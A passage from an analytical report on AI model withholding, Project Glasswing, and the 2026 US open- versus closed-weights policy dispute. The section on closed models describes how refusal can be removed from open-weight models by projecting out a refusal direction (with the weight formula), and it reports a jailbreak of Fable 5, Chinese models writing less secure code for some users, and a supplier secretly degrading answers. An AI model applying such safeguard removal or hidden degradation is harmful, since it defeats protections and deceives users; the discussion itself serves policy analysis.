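| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Two students' copy, August 2019 | About 6 months | Same size, with weights anyone could download |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OPT-175B and BLOOM, May and July 2022 | About 2 years | Same size, with downloadable weights |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Over 4 months | Realistic images from written descriptions, with downloadable weights |
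| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | The leaked weights, 3 March 2023 | 1 week | The same model |
| Mythos Preview (closed rival) | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 16 days | Completed the same simulated attack on a company network |
| Mythos Preview (open-weight rival) | 7 April 2026 | None by the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 | About 3 months at least | Similar skill at building exploits |

The lags measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability, and Stable Diffusion made OpenAI's waiting list less useful without having to match DALL-E 2 in every respect. LLaMA was leaked, so its lag doesn't show how hard the model was to build.

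The two results for Mythos Preview differ because OpenAI put strict limits on the public version of GPT-5.5, whereas Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had no such protection. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped them develop exploits without refusing. It outperformed earlier open-weight models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. An attacker who wanted Mythos Preview's skills without restrictions therefore had to wait much longer than 16 days.

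A long lag doesn't prove that withholding caused it. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, but that an equally powerful model would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. GPT-3's imitators were partly waiting for a price that OpenAI didn't control to fall. With GPT-4, OpenAI also withheld the method. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, results on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, suggest that an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4. The available figures can't establish how much of that lag was due to secrecy and how much to the cost of training.

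#### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when open and closed models reach similar scores. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 at its release in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the lag for any one model is approximate.

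Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models trailed by three months, so the gap has not shrunk steadily. It also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* notes that these models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

Estimates for cyberattacks are more useful for judging the Mythos decision. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute compared the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. According to The Decoder, the institute warned that defenders have less time to prepare.

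These estimates count from a closed model's release. If a company has already used a model privately for months, open-weight developers are further behind the company's best model than estimated.

### Did anyone use the time?

A delay helps most if people use it to do something that stays useful after it ends. OpenAI spent part of DALL-E 2's restricted period improving the filters on its own service, but those filters could not stop anyone from misusing Stable Diffusion. By contrast, a software flaw fixed during a delay stays fixed even if every attacker later gets a model like Mythos Preview.

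The number of repairs is therefore a good measure of Project Glasswing. Anthropic had not published a total when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A month later, on 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75 of them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 repaired across all levels of severity.

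Anthropic gave several explanations. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and that period had not ended. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

By 2 November, the maintainers had repaired 629 of 5,087 reported open-source flaws, or about 12%, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). If open-weight models trailed GPT-5.5 by four to seven months, as the institute estimated, attackers could first have downloaded a similarly skilled model between late August and late November. Most of the reported flaws would still have been unrepaired at that point, or shortly before it. Some of the reports were probably mistaken, however, because Anthropic had sent more than 3,000 of them without outside review.

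*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 repairs in the public ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, 15 of them added since September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already found a mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 repairs and the ledger 202. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the ledger carefully. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can compare the dashboard with the ledger.

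Neither record fairly measures the whole project, because both concern open-source software, while most Glasswing partners were repairing their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the entire ledger shows. In October, Anthropic published figures from 33 organisations. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that these included more than 9,300 patches, against over 135,000 flaws. The number of patches is about 7% of the number of flaws, though one patch can repair several flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the project's true impact was at least five times larger, since the survey covered few partners.

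The flaws may also be less serious than Anthropic first suggested. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude much more often. The maintainers know their own software better, though they may have reason to play down its faults.

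The head start was real, but volunteers could use much less of it than large companies could. Withholding the model for longer would have helped them only if they also got more people to check reports and write repairs. Anthropic was funding some of this work. It also plans to shorten the disclosure period for high and critical flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period may speed up repairs, but it will be hard on maintainers who are already behind.

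Some of the repairs were made without the withheld model. Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer. This suggests that the publicity around Mythos Preview, which prompted many organisations to check their software, may have done as much good as some of the findings.

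### Does the developer's conduct fit its reason?

Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can check whether its conduct fits its explanation. A developer that fears misuse has more reason to show its evidence and say what would make release safe than one that mainly wants to hinder competitors. The table applies six questions to four of the main cases. The Fable 5 column covers the hidden limit on help with AI research as it was at launch.

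| Question | GPT-2 | GPT-4 report | Mythos Preview | Fable 5's hidden limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer publish evidence of the danger? | Little at first, more over nine months | Much on the model's risks, little on the risk of publishing its design | Yes, in detail | Little |
| Could outsiders check it? | Partly, through selected partners | No | Partly, through government tests and confirmed flaws | No |
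| Did the restriction have an end condition? | No clear one | No | Yes, better safeguards, but with no set standard | None announced |
| Did the developer tell users? | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the system card, but not when it affected an answer |
| Did it cost the developer anything? | Little | Little | Probably sales, but it saved computing power | Some trust and perhaps sales |
| Did it fall mainly on rivals? | No | Largely, but also on researchers | No | Yes, but also on researchers |

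Some questions are more informative than others in a given case, so counting the favourable answers would be a mistake. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers build dangerous systems with Fable 5. A restriction with that purpose would affect rivals even if Anthropic had no commercial motive. The secrecy counts more heavily against Anthropic, because that purpose did not require it.

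GPT-4 is the easiest case to interpret. Competition explains why OpenAI withheld the model's size, whereas the company's evidence that the model could be misused doesn't. Ilya Sutskever openly gave competition as a reason, so the company's conduct fit its explanation, even though that explanation had less to do with safety.

OpenAI did better on GPT-2, mainly because it told people what it was doing and eventually published the model. The weakest part of its approach was that it set no condition for ending the delay, so nobody could tell whether nine months was too long.

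Safety best explains Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, but the evidence remains hard to check. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also complained that the company refused to release details and asked for trust instead. That complaint was fair in June, when Anthropic had published few of its findings, though publishing unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers. His claim about the model's ability is harder to reconcile with the government tests, which measured whole attacks as well as the search for flaws.

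Anthropic's later conduct is also evidence of whether the restriction was temporary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that after Anthropic expanded its verification programme in October, many ordinary businesses, universities and individual researchers could qualify for the lowest level of access.

The same article reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. At the lowest level of special access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. At the middle level they blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times. Anthropic has therefore kept offensive work tightly restricted while giving more people access, as one would expect if it feared attackers. But it still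 decides who qualifies, jointly with the US government for the highest level.

### Why mixed motives are common

Seger and colleagues note that large labs have restricted access because of concerns about both competition and misuse. These concerns usually go together, since a more capable model tends to be both more dangerous and more valuable. Even a company that cares only about safety will therefore often make decisions that are also profitable.

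For the same reason, a commercial benefit doesn't refute a safety reason. A model that can break into hospitals' computers is just as dangerous if its developer makes money by withholding it. To prove the decision wrong, a critic would have to show that the danger was small, that the delay could not reduce it, or that people lost more than they gained. The developer's profit is irrelevant to the first two, though it may be a reason to examine the evidence more closely.

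Withholding a model is weaker evidence of good intentions when the lab benefits commercially from it. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to put safety first or profit first, and that a safety-first lab would withhold a certain model 90% of the time. If withholding is profitable enough that a profit-first lab would do it 80% of the time, then seeing the model withheld should raise the observer's confidence that the lab puts safety first only from 50% to about 53%. If a profit-first lab would withhold it only 10% of the time, the same decision should raise that confidence to 90%.

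The most revealing decisions are therefore those where safety and profit conflict, such as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and its licensing of GPT-3 to Microsoft.

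## How have these cases been used in the dispute over open and closed AI?

In July 2026, whether developers should publish their models' weights became a dispute over US policy. A strong Chinese open-weight model had alarmed American officials, and more than 270 companies and organisations signed a letter asking the government not to restrict such models. Anthropic refused to sign, though it denied wanting a ban. Both sides have drawn lessons from GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, and the record supports some of those lessons much better than others.

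### The case for closed models

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can repair a safeguard after someone gets past it. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. If people had been running Fable 5 on their own computers, Anthropic could not have made them install the new classifier.

They could also have removed the safeguards trained into the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed how easy this can be. They compared the internal numbers of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests, as researchers do to find a steering vector, and found a direction, r, that the models used to represent refusal. If r has length 1, replacing each grid of weights W that feeds into those numbers with W − rrᵀW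 stops the model from producing that direction. The altered models seldom refused harmful requests, and their other abilities barely changed. Tom's Hardware reports in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* that people can now easily download a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, without its safeguards.

Dario Amodei is especially worried about biology. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deliver. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders. He thinks tests should settle the question.

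Rival states can also use published weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for intelligence work, although Meta's licence banned military use. Meta replied that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own. This argument for closed models has since weakened because, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Amodei himself thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. That danger would be the same whether or not other Chinese models were open.

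### The case for open models

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter of 24 July, argues that keeping a model closed doesn't by itself make it safe. People can still break into it or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If a whole economy relies on a few closed models, one failure affects many users at once. When a model is open, many researchers can look for its faults and develop safeguards. The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

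OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards on closed models blocked the security work. This is a strong example in the case for open models, though a vetting programme that admits defenders quickly could solve the same problem without giving the model to everyone.

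The signatories compare open-weight models with open-source software, which now runs much of the internet. The comparison is good on competition and cost, but weaker on security. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. A software patch also protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker can keep using the old version of a model. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released. Outsiders still learn a lot from having them. Arditi and colleagues could not have discovered how refusal works in these models through an API, and their finding can help developers build better safeguards as well as help people remove existing ones.

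Artzi notes that open-source software depends largely on labour that engineers choose to contribute, while training a large model also takes expensive hardware and energy. A company that publishes a model's weights needs another way to recover what it spent on training.

Other supporters of openness care most about who controls research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". At a protest in San Francisco the day after the letter came out, the AI researcher Mahesh Lambe accused the leading labs of "hoarding intelligence".

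Konwinski makes a more careful version of this argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not want openness at all costs. But he objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work on the most advanced AI and which research they may do. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for a research commons, where scientists could work with the strongest models without joining a private lab. He admits that the commons could not match the largest labs' budgets.

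The two sides differ most clearly over when to act. The letter's signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. His approach suits open-weight models because they can't be recalled, and by the time one has caused harm, people everywhere may have copies. But a sensible test would have to measure what a model can do after users strip out its safeguards, and that would be harder for an open-weight model to pass. The rule could therefore stop developers from publishing the strongest open-weight models, even if it applied equally to closed ones.

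### OpenAI and Meta change their policies

In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model, Sam Altman answered questions on Reddit and wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy was not its highest priority.

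That August, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, while keeping its strongest models closed. It had delayed the release for more safety tests, and Altman explained that nobody can take weights back once they are out. To estimate the worst that users might turn the larger model into, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which was more than the company had been able to do for GPT-2. The resulting model still did not reach the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

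Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward". But in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model. Meta was among the first to sign the July letter, while its best model was still closed. On 10 August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, and promised to publish Spark's weights as well. According to NDTV, Zuckerberg argued in an essay that concentrating AI in a few companies is itself a danger, and used OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

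Companies do not always favour openness when they are behind and secrecy when they are ahead. OpenAI's change partly fits that pattern, because it came when DeepSeek's success made open-weight models popular, but Meta closed its best model while it was still trying to catch up. Both changes confirm Nick Bostrom's warning that a company can reverse a policy of openness whenever it likes. But a reversal applies only to future models, so people who have already downloaded Llama can keep using it.

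### The letters of July 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 set off the dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes it as approaching the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, though government testers found it well behind them in cybersecurity. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude and raised the possibility of sanctions. According to Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the administration was also considering a trade blacklist that would effectively stop many American businesses from using such models.

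Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The *Journal* adds that both had talked to the administration about possible restrictions on Chinese developers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress by Chinese labs was "not an argument against openness" but showed that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models. OpenAI did not explain how open models would fit into that framework.

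On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter in his first post on X. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

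The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the three biggest names missing from the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI signed within hours, according to the *Journal*, and Google followed shortly afterwards. Altman wrote that he wanted America to win in both open and proprietary AI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) records that more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon and SpaceX, had signed by 3 August.

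OpenAI could sign the letter without giving up its complaints about Chinese labs. The letter calls distillation a widely used technique and warns against sweeping restrictions on it, but says that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" may need a legal response. It also doesn't ask any signatory to publish a model. Signing required very little of OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that the company had changed its mind.

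Anthropic was then the only leading American lab that had not signed. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he asked the government to keep advanced chips out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers.

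Sacks and other critics suspected Anthropic of trying to hold back its Chinese competitors, but the coverage of their accusations includes no evidence that Anthropic had proposed a ban. Amodei's denial is narrow, because a company can oppose a ban on open-weight models as a category and still support measures that would make the strongest of them harder to build or publish. All three of his proposals could have that effect, whatever his reasons for them.

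### How both sides use the precedents

Neither the letter nor the main text of Amodei's reply mentions GPT-2, Mythos or Fable 5. Others have done more to bring these cases into the dispute.

#### GPT-2

Sceptics' standard example of a false alarm is GPT-2. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, and it has not caused the flood of propaganda that OpenAI feared. That supports the view that OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but it does not show that later warnings are false, since Anthropic had much stronger evidence for its warning about Mythos Preview.

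People who favour caution treat GPT-2 as an early example of responsible practice. The record supports their case for releasing a model in steps and studying each step. But GPT-2 is a poor precedent for keeping weights closed permanently, since OpenAI published the model's weights after nine months.

#### Mythos Preview

Supporters of closed models can cite Mythos Preview as proof that some models are too dangerous to publish immediately. The British government's tests support this argument. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also mentions Mythos as background to the US government's plan for testing new models, so the case has evidently affected policy. But Anthropic withheld the model to give defenders time. That reason weakens once comparable models are widely available, and it doesn't apply to the many open-weight models that are much less capable.

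Critics describe the same case as publicity. According to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), the *Financial Times* counted words about risk, regulation and restrictions in statements by the companies and their chief executives. Such words made up five in every 1,000 from Anthropic in 2026 and 0.6 in every 1,000 from OpenAI. Anthropic therefore talks about these subjects far more, but the count doesn't show that it exaggerates. The critics quoted in that article also blamed Anthropic's warnings for helping to bring on the export controls that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 away from customers in June.

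#### Fable 5

Fable 5 is the open side's best precedent. Konwinski uses the hidden limit on AI research to argue that a company that controls the most advanced AI can start to see itself as the technology's governor. He objects less to the policy than to Anthropic having "assumed the decision was theirs to make". The *Journal* reports that the episode added to a distrust that began when Anthropic launched products competing with its customers'. Some companies also objected to Anthropic keeping their Fable 5 data for 30 days. Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations and that it won't train models on them.

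The record supports the claim that a supplier can secretly give some customers worse answers, though Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy in response to criticism. The accusations of sabotage in November are much weaker evidence, since nobody has shown that Claude's errors were deliberate.

Running an open-weight model protects a customer from changes made after the download, but not from anything the developer trained into the model beforehand. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that independent tests found several Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others. A customer can test for such behaviour, but may not know what to look for.

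The government's suspension of Fable 5 supports a different argument for openness. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the suspension made it reasonable for the letter's signatories to worry about government limits. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information and services. In June, one order made Anthropic switch off two models for every customer in the world. An order could not have switched off copies that people had already downloaded, which is an advantage or a danger depending on the model.

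### Who benefits

Almost every party to the dispute would profit from winning it.

| Party | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | They sell access to closed models, and cheap alternatives reduce what they can charge |
| Nvidia | More organisations running their own models means more buyers for its chips; it also owns Hugging Face and makes open models |
| Meta | It earns its money from advertising, so free models cost it little and hurt rivals that sell access |
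| Microsoft, Amazon and Google | They can host open models on their cloud services, but also have stakes in closed ones |
| Start-ups and other business customers | Lower prices and less dependence on one supplier |
| University researchers | Models they can examine and alter |
| Chinese developers | Foreign users, including those who would not send their data to a company in China |

Artzi points out that Nvidia benefits in another way when many smaller organisations train and run models, because none of them is likely to be strong enough to develop its own chips. He also suspects that China's government supports its open-model labs as part of an industrial policy, though he stresses that outsiders can't tell how independent those labs are. Chinese developers do not always choose openness. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but in 2025 it kept the large Qwen3-Max closed.

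Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. He says these rules would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models (Fortune, 2026).

*AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) extends the charge to the whole American AI industry. Customers can easily switch between chatbots, so a lab that has spent billions on a model may lose its customers as soon as a rival releases a better one. The labs could escape this by agreeing not to compete, but such an agreement would break antitrust law and leave the market to Chinese open-weight models. In Doctorow's view, the labs might win both permission to stop competing and protection from China by talking about dangerous superintelligence.

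Doctorow published this six days after Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development. The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Doctorow is therefore right that the labs' safety proposals include measures that would benefit them commercially.

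Amodei responds that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". He supports proposals that would exempt less capable models from testing, including those from start-ups and universities. An Anthropic spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company's restrictions were necessary to keep its models safe and stop adversaries from using them to create severe risks. Anthropic has also endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the state sue companies that don't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. A large company can afford such tests more easily than a small one, but the bill would also expose Anthropic to lawsuits.

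The history of these companies counts against the strongest form of Doctorow's charge. OpenAI's founders discussed withholding dangerous technology in 2015 and 2016, when they had no product to protect, and Anthropic held back its first Claude at great commercial cost. Both are hard to explain by fear of competition alone. But sincere people can propose rules that favour their own company, so it makes more sense to judge the rules than the motives behind them.

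The Manhattan Institute suggests that labs accepting protection from antitrust law should have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have checked them for danger. This condition would test how much the labs want to cooperate, and would let them cooperate on security without making customers wholly dependent on closed models. The plan would work only if the published models were good enough to compete with Chinese ones yet safe enough to release, and the institute admits that few models may meet both conditions.

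### US policy up to December 2026

The American government had mostly supported open weights before the July dispute. In 2024, a Commerce Department agency concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting them. In January 2025, the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, and its AI Action Plan that July encouraged American companies to develop open models.

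In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary pre-release testing, in which companies could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before launch. Officials discussed the finished framework with the companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking. Executives considered it risky to skip the voluntary tests.

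The exemption for open models was probably meant to help American companies compete with Chinese ones, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. From a safety perspective it looks backwards, because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after launch, while testing before release is the only chance to stop a dangerous open one. The exemption matters less while open models trail closed ones by several months, since the government will usually have seen similar abilities in a closed model first, but it would matter a great deal if an open model took the lead.

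The government had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview given to big companies, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the government to release the text. Large closed labs have to deal with the tests but know the rules, while a small company planning its own closed model may not know them.

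Congress has focused on competition with China. In September, it advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and require regular public notices about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in China's state-run Global Times, called this a double standard.

In November, Republicans on two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises its evidence. In August, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, because they are already interested in comparing prices. But its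 figures leave out companies that run open models on their own machines.

Uren found the report vague about the security risks of using these models, but liked its proposal that the United States develop its own alternatives. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so when OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor in August, Anysphere already had a model that no American lab could withdraw.

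The chairs of the two committees urged the administration to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, and to give American developers of open-weight models more access to computing power. The administration was considering a milder rule that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A White House official told Reuters on 24 November that the administration strongly supported open-weight models.

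Huang, the open side's best-known advocate, resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the two men intervened partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models.

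Huang testified to a Senate committee on 3 December about how Nvidia's chips were reaching China. In his written statement he again defended open models, but said that both open and closed models should be used with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". That is closer to Amodei's position than the July letter was, though Huang did not endorse mandatory tests before release.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had urged lawmakers the day before to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Democrats will soon control Congress, having won both houses in November, and their Senate leader has promised to investigate both Nvidia's leadership and the Trump administration (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).
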